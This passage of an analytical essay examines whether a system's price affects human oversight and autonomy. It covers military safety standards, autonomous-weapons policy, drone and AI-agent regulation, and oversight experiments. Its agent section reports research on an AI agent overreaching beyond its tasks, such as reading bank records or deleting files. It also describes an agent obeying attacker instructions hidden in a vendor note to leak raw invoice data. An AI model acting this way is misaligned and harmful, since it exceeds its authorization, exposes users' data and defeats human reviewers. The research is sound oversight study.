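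Some central control remains. In July 2026, the Department of War (the Pentagon)'s *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* put a single manager in charge of most programs to develop, buy and field unmanned systems, including small drones.

### A standard that combines price and autonomy

The US Department of Defense's main standard for engineering safety, *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012), rates financial loss and harm on the same scale. Its worst category of accident, "catastrophic", covers a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a financial loss of $10 million or more. Losing a $12 million aircraft with nobody aboard is therefore in the same category as an accident in which a $500 drone kills someone.

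For software, engineers then assess how much control the program has over the hazard. They combine this with the severity of the accident to get a number from 1 to 5, which determines how rigorously they must check the software. The table omits software with no effect on safety, which always gets a 5. It shows only the criteria for financial loss and death, though each column also has criteria for injuries and environmental damage.

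| What the software does | Death, or loss of $10 million or more | $1 million to $10 million | $100,000 to $1 million | Under $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls the hazard, with no chance for anyone or anything to step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Controls the hazard, but leaves time for a safety mechanism or person to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Issues commands that something or someone else must complete | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
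| Only supplies information for decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

At level 1, the developers must analyze the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Level 2 drops the code analysis, level 3 also drops the design analysis, and level 4 requires only safety testing.

Suppose a $12 million uncrewed aircraft flies only over empty ocean, so a crash can't hurt anyone. If its software can steer it into the sea before anyone could react, the software is at level 1. The software stays at level 1 even if an operator has time to intervene. If it can only propose maneuvers that an operator must confirm, it moves to level 2, and the developers can skip the code analysis.

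If a manufacturer found a way to build the aircraft for $50,000, its software would move to level 4 however much control it had, so the developers would save nothing by keeping an operator involved. Under this standard, a lower price therefore makes autonomy easier to justify, as long as the aircraft stays over the ocean. If the same aircraft flew over a town, where it could kill someone, its software would return to level 1.

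The standard allows autonomy in expensive systems but makes it harder to prove safe, which gives developers some reason to keep people involved. The incentive is uneven, though, because the categories are so broad. A fall in price from $12 million to $8 million would change nothing for the fully autonomous version, and a $10 million loss is treated the same as a $1 billion one. Under the basic rule, the second would justify a hundred times as much spending.

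The military has kept this approach. The current edition is still 882E, with a change that the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) dates to September 2023. DeLuca's slides link that change to a Pentagon plan for reducing harm to civilians. They also describe a plan to ask outside standards bodies whether they could write a replacement or adapt one of their own standards. The Air Force (2026) was still using 882E in its safety instructions in May 2026.

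### Weapons

Price is not a factor in the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems* (Directive 3000.09) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The January 2023 version defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Most such weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding.

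Under the directive, a $700 drone that picks its own human targets needs the same approval as an expensive missile that does. The directive doesn't apply to unarmed craft, whether a hand-launched scout or a surveillance aircraft that costs more than $100 million. So the rule distinguishes between systems by whether they are armed, not by what they cost.

The rules exempt supervised weapons from the senior review when they defend bases or ships with people aboard against very fast or very numerous attacks. A person would be too slow to approve each shot in such an attack, but must still be able to stop the weapon.

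In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite the policy, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the department would protect troops and allies if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgment. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 had apparently already dropped the requirement for human judgment. But Gallego's letter, written five months after that memo, still called the directive the core policy. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July. That month a Senate panel approved its own rules on AI and autonomous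 weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

Human Rights Watch describes the January memo as an effort to adopt AI faster and achieve military dominance. This competitive argument would apply just as well to expensive weapons. If the revised directive allows more autonomy, falling drone prices will be at most a secondary reason.

Just Security also notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous in the field. Neither the technical ability of these weapons nor their price limits their autonomy.

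### Weight as a stand-in for harm

Civil drone rules in the United States and Europe mostly depend on how badly a drone could hurt someone. To fly over people in the United States, a drone must generally weigh no more than 0.55 pounds and have no exposed blades that could cut skin, or its manufacturer must show that a collision would cause only limited injury. The limit is the injury a rigid object would cause by transferring 11 foot-pounds of energy in one category, and 25 foot-pounds in another that restricts where the drone may fly. In the European Union, one class of drone that may fly close to bystanders must weigh less than 900 grams or transfer less than 80 joules to a person's head in a collision.

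Since kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, a fast $300 drone can face tighter rules than a slow $3,000 one. But heavy drones tend to cost more, so these rules will usually lead to closer supervision of expensive drones, even though the regulators weren't trying to protect the owners' money.

The Federal Aviation Administration's basic rule for small drones, which dates from 2016, allows each pilot to fly only one drone at a time without a waiver. The rule covers drones under 55 pounds, almost exactly the ones that the Pentagon now counts as consumables and lets its own people expend like ammunition. The FAA still requires a pilot for each one, mainly because civilian drones fly over and among people who never agreed to the risk.

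A drone's weight can stop being a good measure of the harm it could do. In 2010 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US civil aviation accidents, defined drone accidents partly by a weight of at least 300 pounds. Without that minimum, it would have had to investigate many small crashes "with no significant safety issues", as AIN's *NTSB Redefines UAS Criteria for Accident Investigation* (2022) recounts. By 2022 lighter drones hadn't become more expensive, but people were using them for more dangerous jobs, flying them beyond their pilots' sight and over populated areas. The NTSB (2022) therefore replaced the weight threshold with a test of whether the drone has an airworthiness certificate.

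Market-access rules for trading firms and safety standards for industrial robots are also meant to prevent harm to others, but they rely more on hard limits than on human supervision.

### AI systems and agents

The EU AI Act requires human oversight for "high-risk" systems, a category that depends largely on how a system is used, not on its price. A program that ranks job applicants, for example, is high-risk even if it is free. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to disregard or override its output and to stop it. The level of oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

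Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve each decision beforehand. The exception is systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A false match could send the wrong person to jail, even if the software was cheap. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months.

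The Act categorizes a whole system by its purpose, which fits AI agents badly because an office agent may summarize a document in one step and delete a database in the next. A companion report on agents to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) focuses on individual actions instead. It recommends human decisions at defined points, depending on an action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility. Singapore's own framework, which the companion report cites, says organizations should require approval at significant checkpoints, including high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior and limits set by the user.

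Safin and Balta's distinction between approving an action and being able to undo it explains why reversibility matters. If an agent files a document in the wrong folder, a person can find the mistake the next day and move it to the right one. Reviewing the work afterwards is then nearly as good as approving it beforehand, and much less disruptive. For a payment to a stranger, only approval beforehand is likely to help.

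Bengio and colleagues also give necessity as a reason, because people can't approve every action as agents carry out longer chains of actions. The companion report therefore recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. In the basic rule, a good record lowers p, which reduces the value of supervision. The recommendation doesn't depend on the cost of replacing the agent.

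These principles carry less authority than Article 14. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of leading AI companies, worked on the Consensus, but it describes itself as a scientific consensus, not a policy document. It is better evidence of what specialists currently agree on than of what an agent's owner must do.

### Training compute

Lawmakers have come much closer to using price when regulating the companies that develop AI models. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

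The amount of computing used to train a model is closely related to its cost. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million and 10²⁶ about $140 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, made price an explicit criterion and would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million.

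The EU Act uses training compute to approximate what a model can do, and therefore the harm it could cause. Developers can also estimate compute before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. A high threshold exempts universities and small companies, especially clearly when it is set in dollars. Legislators weren't trying to protect developers' investment.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, partly because he thought smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. That objection becomes stronger as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing, just as the 300-pound threshold became less useful once light drones took on riskier work. The EU Act allows for this by letting the European Commission change the threshold or designate a model that falls below it.

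Even where the threshold works well, it applies to the model's developer and gives a company that runs agents on the model no extra duty to watch them.

### Rules and practice

What operators do can differ from what official rules require. Article 14 requires that a person be able to stop a high-risk system, but someone who has to review 200 decisions an hour may never press the stop button. Operators can also be stricter than the rules. Army officials told Breaking Defense that investigations into lost drones were nearly universal but had never been mandatory in every case. Commanders had long been able to write off many losses, but the Army's property manual put the chapters on liability first, and readers assumed they had to investigate. An official in charge of supply policy also blamed a cautious culture dating from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, when a few larger drones strayed into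 other territory and fell into the wrong hands.

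## Experiments: do people supervise more when more is at stake?

Official rules can require more care when more is at stake, but only experiments can show whether people then pay more attention. In most experiments that raised the stakes of a mistake, people checked automation more carefully, though the effect was modest and sometimes absent. The researchers raised the danger to a person, the penalty for an error or the chance of having to explain it, but not the price of the machine.

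### Raising the cost of a mistake

In most laboratory studies of automation, participants lose nothing if they trust the system carelessly. The psychologists Hoesterey and Onnasch developed a virtual-reality test that adds a simulated risk of falling. The participant plays a technician who travels up and down a mast in a capsule and has to cross a ramp to reset frozen equipment. Six of the seven possible atmospheric conditions will damage the ramp unless the technician first applies the right coating. If the technician chooses wrongly, the ramp cracks, and the technician falls unless they hurry back.

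In one experiment with this test, 65 people did the job both half a meter and 70 meters above the ground. Thirty-four of them had a computer aid that named the atmospheric condition and the coating to use. The other 31 had a simpler aid that only narrowed down the possibilities, so they had to read some instruments themselves. Both aids were always right, but the experimenters told participants only that their aid was very reliable and that they should verify its diagnosis for their own safety.

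People who received a full diagnosis checked more of the relevant instruments at 70 meters than at half a meter, and took about 43 seconds per job instead of 39. People with the simpler aid checked about as much at both heights, since they needed the readings anyway. Even at 70 meters, the full-diagnosis group checked less than the other group, and the gap shrank only from 0.94 to 0.69 standard deviations. The full-diagnosis group also checked less as the session went on, especially near the ground. People probably checked a little less than these results suggest, because the analysis left out three people who never checked anything.

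The capsule and ramp were the same at both heights, so price can't explain the extra checking. The danger to the technician can.

Money had a similar effect in a smaller experiment, in which sixteen adults aged 18 to 28 and sixteen aged 65 to 74 did a counting task with an imperfect computer aid. When errors cost more, participants were less likely to accept the aid's answer without counting for themselves. The younger adults adjusted more. Overall, participants relied on the aid too little, much as Sheridan and Rouse's participants had sampled a signal too often.

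Other results are mixed. In a route-planning task by Perkins and colleagues (2010), participants relied less on the automated planner when they were told of worse hazards on the road. Lyons and Stokes (2012) seemed to find the opposite in a military navigation task, where a higher risk of attack led people to rely more on an automated tool and less on a human adviser. But the adviser gave no reasons and, in the high-risk version, always contradicted the records of past attacks, so people may have been rejecting bad advice. Sato and colleagues (2020) warned some participants that they would have to repeat the experiment if they performed poorly. These participants felt considerably more at risk, but in general they didn't perform differently, divide their attention differently or trust the automation any less.

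Higher stakes can also make people's reliance on a system depend more on their trust in it. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey and Handley, 2016) describes an experiment in which 88 people did a simulated flying task with an imperfect alarm system. The high-risk group believed that poor performance would mean staying longer without extra pay. False alarms made people respond to fewer alarms, and missed problems made them less willing to relax when the system was silent. Trust in the system helped explain these reactions only in the high-risk group.

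*How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice* (Su, 2026) found that whether people followed an AI's advice about cybersecurity and public health depended mostly on how competent and reliable they thought the AI was. Warm feelings toward the AI predicted adherence only when the perceived risk was low. If this carries over to supervision, an operator with a lot at stake will supervise less mainly because a system has a good record, and making the system cheaper won't improve its record.

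A good record can also make people relax too much. In one experiment, participants imagined going on a safari holiday and leaving a robot at home to feed their cat. They could call to check on it, but they made fewer calls as the robot kept doing its job, even though the cat could die if the robot stopped.

### Making people answer for mistakes

The accountability experiments build on research into errors that people make because they have an automated aid. In *Automation*, Skitka reports an experiment in which 80 students watched gauges and a map during simulated flights. Half of them had an aid that announced events but failed to mention six out of 100. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew that the gauges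 were always accurate and the aid wasn't. Overall, students with the aid still did better, handling about 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with about 84 for students without it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability reduces errors in using an automated aid. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer events that the aid had failed to announce and followed fewer of its instructions when other information contradicted them.

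Professional pilots didn't react the same way. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerized cockpits fly simulated flights. Making some of them accountable had no significant effect on their performance, possibly because airline work had already made them feel about as accountable as they were going to. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and careful people may well both feel accountable and check more.

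Later tests are few and small. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 undergraduates a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but the difference disappeared when students were held accountable. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, looked for published work on accountability and automation and found only this experiment and the one from 2000.

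Wilkins added a test in which 40 people managed resources alongside an AI agent. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half were told that nobody was collecting data. The first group shared more resources with the agent, a result published in León, Chiou and Wilkins's *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*. But sharing is a form of cooperation, so the result doesn't show whether people checked the agent more closely. The groups also differed in whether they thought anyone was recording their behavior, not only in whether they would have to explain it.

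These experiments probably understate how strongly accountability can affect people at work, because an interview with a researcher is much less daunting than an Army investigation into a lost drone. They also can't show whether accountability makes people avoid a system, because participants have to do the task. Some of the soldiers who feared an investigation left their drones unused. Accountability may therefore lead some operators to supervise a system more closely and others to avoid it.

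### Losing a machine instead of a person

Military leaders seem to react less strongly to losing a machine than to losing a crew. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist, ran war games in which national security professionals managed an international crisis. In some games the adversary shot down a drone, and in others it shot down an aircraft with people aboard. Players who lost only a drone escalated less.

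A real crisis from 2019 fits this result. Iran shot down a US surveillance drone that cost more than $100 million, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The drone cost more than many crewed fighters, so the lack of a crew appears to have mattered more than the price.

The games measured how leaders retaliate after losing an aircraft, not how closely anyone supervises it beforehand. Replacing a crewed aircraft with a drone also removes the risk of crew deaths and changes what leaders must explain to the public, so even a direct effect on supervision couldn't be attributed to price alone.

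### Approving the actions of AI agents

Experiments with AI agents have mostly varied how people supervise rather than what is at stake, but they still show how much protection a given amount of attention provides.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI agent through 18 actions in a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, which Yan calls "overreach", went beyond those tasks, for example by reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

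One group approved or denied every action. A second decided only on actions that an automated reviewer hadn't already allowed. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Automated reviewer first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
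| Approval requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |
| Share of overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

After statistical adjustment, the standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action did (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rules failed mostly because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and then often said yes when the agent asked. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that the agent carried out under the rules.

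The automated reviewer was better than the participants at catching overreach. It referred all seven overreach actions to a person, along with three necessary ones, and participants approved the overreach actions 46% of the time. If the system had simply blocked everything the reviewer referred, it would have stopped all the overreach but also three of the eleven necessary actions. Yan wrote the scenario, so a real reviewer might be less accurate, but accurate flagging wasn't enough to make people refuse.

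Participants responded to an action's possible consequences, but only roughly. Of the 34 who decided on each action individually, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which is fairly harmless, while only seven let it post publicly that the user was traveling. But four quite different actions each got 12 approvals: buying $12 of travel insurance, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions and reading private messages. Participants spent about eight seconds on each decision, which may not be long enough to weigh a small purchase against a permanent deletion.

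Some approvals may have been sensible, because a person can welcome travel insurance without having asked for it. That can't explain all of them, because participants gave approval in 24 of the 56 cases where an "ask" rule had them decide on an action they had earlier said the agent should never take.

Yan's participants risked no real money or data. People might be more careful with their own bank accounts, or less careful after months of routine requests. The group that decided on every action approved about 73% of all requests, including necessary ones, while users of Anthropic's coding agent approved about 93% in real work. Yan also added 19 people to the standing-rules group later, without random assignment, but the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, among the people assigned at random.

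### What a better display can do

People may approve harmful actions because the request doesn't show why they are harmful. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a vendor's note and copies raw invoice data into a report, then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so a reviewer can see the problem only by connecting the request to something the agent did several steps earlier.

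Hossain and colleagues ran an experiment in which 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
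| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of organizing the same information around consequences is less certain. The adjusted rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with that display, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display.

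The supervisor from the earlier example, who must approve 200 agent actions an hour, has 18 seconds for each. These volunteers spent about that long on each request when they saw the short description, and they approved more than half of the unsafe ones. At the volunteers' speed with the best display, the supervisor could review only about 108 actions an hour. Real supervisors would probably also catch a smaller share of unsafe requests than these volunteers did, because such requests are much rarer in ordinary work and people stop expecting them.

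Hossain and colleagues also tested the program that traces where an agent's files came from. When they let it block actions by itself, one agent's rate of unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work. The tasks were different, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the volunteers' results, but they suggest that a hard limit can work better than a clearer request for approval.

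People can also supervise better when an agent has more autonomy and asks for approval less often. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, had 450 people use an agent that chatted with simulated colleagues or relatives on their behalf. Some had to approve every message, some approved only messages that another model had flagged as containing sensitive information, and some could only watch. People who approved only the flagged messages felt more in control than those who approved everything. They were also better at spotting leaks of private information, presumably because they saved their attention for the messages that needed it.

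A more convenient display can also make people overconfident. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of 12 people each with an agent that browses the web. In the first study, people and the agent together got the cost of a family's aquarium tickets wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. In the third, a redesigned display helped participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. When people using the new display missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the old display were. With so few participants, the size of these effects is very uncertain, but a supervisor's confidence is a poor measure of how well the supervision is working. Yan's participants also reported high control in all three groups, including the one that blocked the least.

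### An experiment on price

No published experiment appears to have varied the price of a system while keeping the possible harm the same. A fairly simple experiment could do this.

Suppose participants supervise a simulated delivery drone that flies by itself. Half learn that it costs $500 to replace, and half that it costs $50,000. For half of each group, the drone flies over empty fields. For the other half, it flies over a town, where a crash could do $1 million of damage that its owner must pay for. Before each flight, participants choose whether the drone must ask permission for every leg of the route, fly unless they interrupt it, or fly alone. They can also pay a few cents from their bonus to check on it. This would measure both how much autonomy they grant the drone and how closely they monitor it.

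The researcher would have to make participants believe that both drones fail equally often. Otherwise participants might check the $500 drone more because they expect something cheap to break, which could hide or even reverse the effect of price.

The experiment would also have to vary participants' own losses separately from the drone's price. In one version, a crash would cost them $2 of their bonus whichever drone they had. If they still supervised the $50,000 drone more closely, price would matter in itself, perhaps because people feel they should take care of valuable things. In a second version, crashing the expensive drone would cost them more of their bonus. If price affected supervision only in this version, the effect would come from accountability.

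The flights over the town would test whether people follow the basic rule or just look at the drone's price. The more expensive drone raises the owner's total loss a hundredfold over the fields, but by only about 5% over the town, where $1 million of damage is at stake. If people follow the rule, price should therefore make almost no difference over the town.

The experiment would need to be larger than most of those described above. If the share of legs that people check typically varies by 30 percentage points from person to person, detecting a 10-point effect of price with 80% probability would take about 280 participants. Detecting a 10-point difference in that effect between fields and the town would take about 1,130. Since pilots didn't respond to accountability the way students did, the experiment would be worth repeating with people who fly drones for a living.

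## Drones: cheap ones flown by hand, costly ones that fly themselves

Armed forces own drones costing from a few hundred dollars to more than $100 million, so their practice is a rough test of how price affects autonomy. In flight, the more expensive drones tend to need less piloting, roughly the opposite of what we would expect if operators let cheap machines run by themselves. A pilot steers a typical $500 attack drone by hand until impact, while the Global Hawk, one of the US military's most expensive drones, flies a preprogrammed route, including the takeoff and landing.

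### Along the price scale

The cheapest military drones are mostly first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from an onboard camera. A US Army drone pilot told MilitarySpot that a whole setup costs about $400 to $500 and a beginner can build one in four hours, but that it is hard to fly at first. In *Empowering the Edge*, retired generals Hinote and Ryan write that such drones still need at least one operator each, and often more.

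The Global Hawk's crew mostly monitors the aircraft and runs its sensors. But planners spend three to five weeks writing and checking each flight plan, according to *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), a Federal Aviation Administration review of military drones. As with the Mars rovers, people do most of their checking before the machine moves.

Attritable drones are supposed to fall between these extremes, but officials disagree about the price range. *Attritable Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Milonas, Knight and Hundman, 2024) cites an Air Force range of $2 million to $20 million and a proposal in Congress for a $10 million price cap on attritable aircraft that fly alongside crewed jets. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, estimated in 2023 that the Pentagon's Replicator program, which aimed to field thousands of attritable drones, could spend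 an average of only $8,000 to $400,000 per drone.

The table uses these figures, 2003 prices from Williams for the older aircraft, and the Air Force's 2024 estimate for its planned uncrewed fighters, reported in *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement* (Klare, 2025).

| Drone | Price per aircraft | People | Automated in flight | Who decides to strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPV attack drone | From about $400 | At least one pilot each | Little | The pilot, who steers it into the target |
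| Attritable drone, as planned for Replicator | $8,000 to $400,000 on average | One operator for several | Most of the flight, even without a radio link | Depends on the drone; many would be unarmed |
| Shadow | $325,000 | A ground crew | Holding a chosen course; landing | Nobody; it does surveillance |
| MQ-9 Reaper | $6 million without sensors | A flight crew, plus maintenance and targeting crews | Takeoff and landing, on upgraded aircraft | The crew |
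| Collaborative combat aircraft | $25 million to $30 million | A pilot in another aircraft | Flight, under AI-enabled controls | The pilot authorizes an attack, which the aircraft then carries out |
| RQ-4 Global Hawk | $20 million | A crew that monitors it | Everything from taxiing to landing | Nobody; it is unarmed |

A drone with automated flight can still need many people. Richard Drake writes in *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a 2026 RUSI commentary, that older types of drone can require up to 150 to 200 people each, counting the maintenance, pilot and targeting crews.

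Automation doesn't rise steadily with price. Of the five main US military drones that Williams reviewed, the cheapest (the Shadow) and the most expensive (the Global Hawk) landed themselves. The three in between, at $650,000, $1.2 million and $2.4 million, needed a pilot to land them.

### Did automatic landing prevent crashes?

The pilot of the Army's Hunter stood beside the runway with a controller much like a hobbyist's. When the aircraft flew toward the pilot, left and right on the controls were reversed. The Navy's Pioneer used the same method, while the Air Force's Predator had a pilot in a ground station who watched a forward camera with a narrow, 30-degree view. The last column below is Williams's count of landing errors or landing-system failures divided by all accidents of that type of drone.

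| Drone | Who or what landed it | Accidents | Share involving human error or related problems | Share blamed on landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter | Pilot beside the runway | 32 | 47% | 22% (pilot error) |
| Pioneer | Pilot watching from the ground or ship | 239 | 28% | 19% (pilot error) |
| Predator | Pilot using a camera | 12 | 67% | 8% (pilot error) |
| Shadow | Automatic system | 24 | 21% | 25% (system failure) |

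None of the Shadow's accidents came from a landing error by a pilot on the runway, but its automatic landing system accounted for about as large a share of them as pilots' landing errors did of the Hunter's. Williams doesn't report how many times each drone landed, so the automatic system could still have failed much less often per landing than the pilots did. In Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes* (2009), an executive at the Shadow's manufacturer said that the drone had flown more than 100,000 missions with the system and that it had caused very few landing incidents. The manufacturer had an interest in saying so, but the number of missions makes a high failure rate unlikely.

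The Predator is a better test of whether price explains the difference, because the Army landed its own version of the same aircraft automatically, while the Air Force required a fully qualified pilot at all times. By March 2009 the Air Force had lost 65 of its 195 Predators in serious accidents, and 15% of the accidents happened during landing. John Young, the Pentagon's departing head of acquisition, criticized the Air Force for not budgeting for automatic landing and estimated that it could have prevented about a sixth of the losses (Malenic, in *Pentagon Raps Air Force For Omitting Auto-Landing Feature On Predator Drones*). That would be about 11 aircraft, worth some $26 million at the 2003 price without sensors.

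The two services flew similar aircraft, so replacement cost can't explain why they chose differently. The Register's *USAF slammed for pranging Predators on manual* (2009) attributed the choice to the Air Force's philosophy about who should fly. It also warned that news outlets had reported Young's figures differently and that his staff had issued corrections. Landing was probably only part of the problem, since most of the Predator accidents that Williams linked to human factors involved procedural errors. In one, a pilot accidentally erased the aircraft's onboard memory in flight.

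The basic rule assumes that a person prevents some failures. If the person causes more crashes than they prevent, r is negative, and a higher price is a reason to grant the machine more autonomy. Costly aircraft can therefore end up flying themselves even though their owners badly want to avoid losing them.

The Air Force eventually automated takeoff and landing on the MQ-9, the Predator's larger successor. It finished testing in October 2020, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *MQ-9 Program Office completes ATLC testing*. The manufacturer told FlightGlobal that automation reduces human error in the phases of flight where most accidents happen. The Air Force also wanted to send fewer people abroad. A deployment that once took about 55 maintainers now takes 10, though a crew must still monitor each takeoff and landing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9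 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*.

Drones with automatic landing can still crash for many other reasons. Accident rates for the Shadow and the Gray Eagle, both of which can land themselves, rose in fiscal years 2019 to 2021, and the U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* attributes most drone accidents to equipment failure.

### Why cheap drones are becoming more autonomous

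Jamming is probably the most direct reason to let a cheap drone fly itself. In Ukraine, Russian forces have used it to cut the radio link between drones and their pilots. Both sides also locate drone operators by their radio signals and fire at them. A drone that can finish its task without a link isn't stopped by losing it, and its operator is harder to locate.

Hinote and Ryan note that engineers can harden a drone's radio link against jamming, but the added cost and weight make this less practical for the cheapest drones. The owner of a $500 drone may find it cheaper to add some autonomy, whereas the owner of a $30 million aircraft can pay for a better radio and keep a person in control.

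Jamming doesn't always lead to autonomy. In the first contest of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance program, held in early 2026, a pilot flew the highest-scoring drone through a 12.4-mile fiber-optic cable. It scored 99.3 points, against 87.5 for the runner-up (Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*). A cable works well near a front line, but the Taiwan Strait is about 100 miles wide, so the case for autonomy is stronger there.

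Losing the link is a problem for expensive drones too. In September 2009, the Air Force lost contact with an MQ-9 over Afghanistan and shot it down after it failed to enter its failsafe mode. The 2020 landing tests included a landing without a link. Engineers therefore had a reason to automate the MQ-9 whether or not it was disposable.

The other main reasons are large numbers and a shortage of pilots. Drone Dominance planned to spend $150 million on its first 30,000 drones, at $5,000 each. The same money would buy five collaborative combat aircraft at $30 million each. Finding people to control five aircraft is easy, but training 30,000 operators for four weeks each would take about 2,300 person-years. Drake puts the training time for an operator of traditional remotely piloted weapons at three to four weeks. Drones also need new software, sensors or radios every six to 12 weeks to keep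 up with enemy countermeasures, and Drake argues that each update requires more training.

One pilot can fly many one-way drones in succession, so buying 30,000 drones doesn't require 30,000 pilots. CSET put Ukraine's losses at up to 10,000 drones a month in 2023. If each pilot lost five a day, fewer than 70 pilots could account for all of them. The shortage of pilots becomes severe when a commander wants many drones in the air at once. An attack by 500 hand-flown drones needs 500 pilots, whereas 50 people could supervise 500 drones that fly themselves if each person could handle ten. Low prices make attacks of this size affordable, but one pilot per drone is impractical at that scale.

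Pilot scarcity also depends on the job. About 100 military operators flew the drones in the first Drone Dominance contest after just two hours of training on each system, according to IDGA. But in Breaking Defense's *Training, logistics and property accountability* (2026), Colonel Nick Ryan, who directs the Army's drone modernization, said that a soldier who must hit a precise target with an armed FPV drone needs far more skill than one who sends boxes of rations back and forth.

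Much of the pressure to automate a $500 drone comes from jamming and a shortage of pilots rather than from its low price. A low price can even limit a drone's autonomy, because onboard computing costs money. CSET expected most of Replicator's drones to have fairly simple autonomy, partly because training AI for combat is complex and expensive.

### How price changes the way people use drones

Price has a clearer effect on whether people use a drone at all. Hinote and Ryan write that modern military equipment is so valuable that its owners have a strong reason to keep it out of battle. Commanders have also tended to keep scarce aircraft under high-level control, since there were never enough for every front-line unit. Ukraine's forces, by contrast, sent large numbers of cheap commercial drones to the front. This gave junior leaders more freedom to decide when to fly but didn't make the drones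 any more autonomous.

In the US Army, investigations into lost drones worked against this effect. Soldiers nicknamed one drone "the flying FLIPL", after the Financial Liability Investigation of Property Loss that followed a crash, Colonel Ryan said in Breaking Defense's *US Army takes on most effective counter-drone system yet*.

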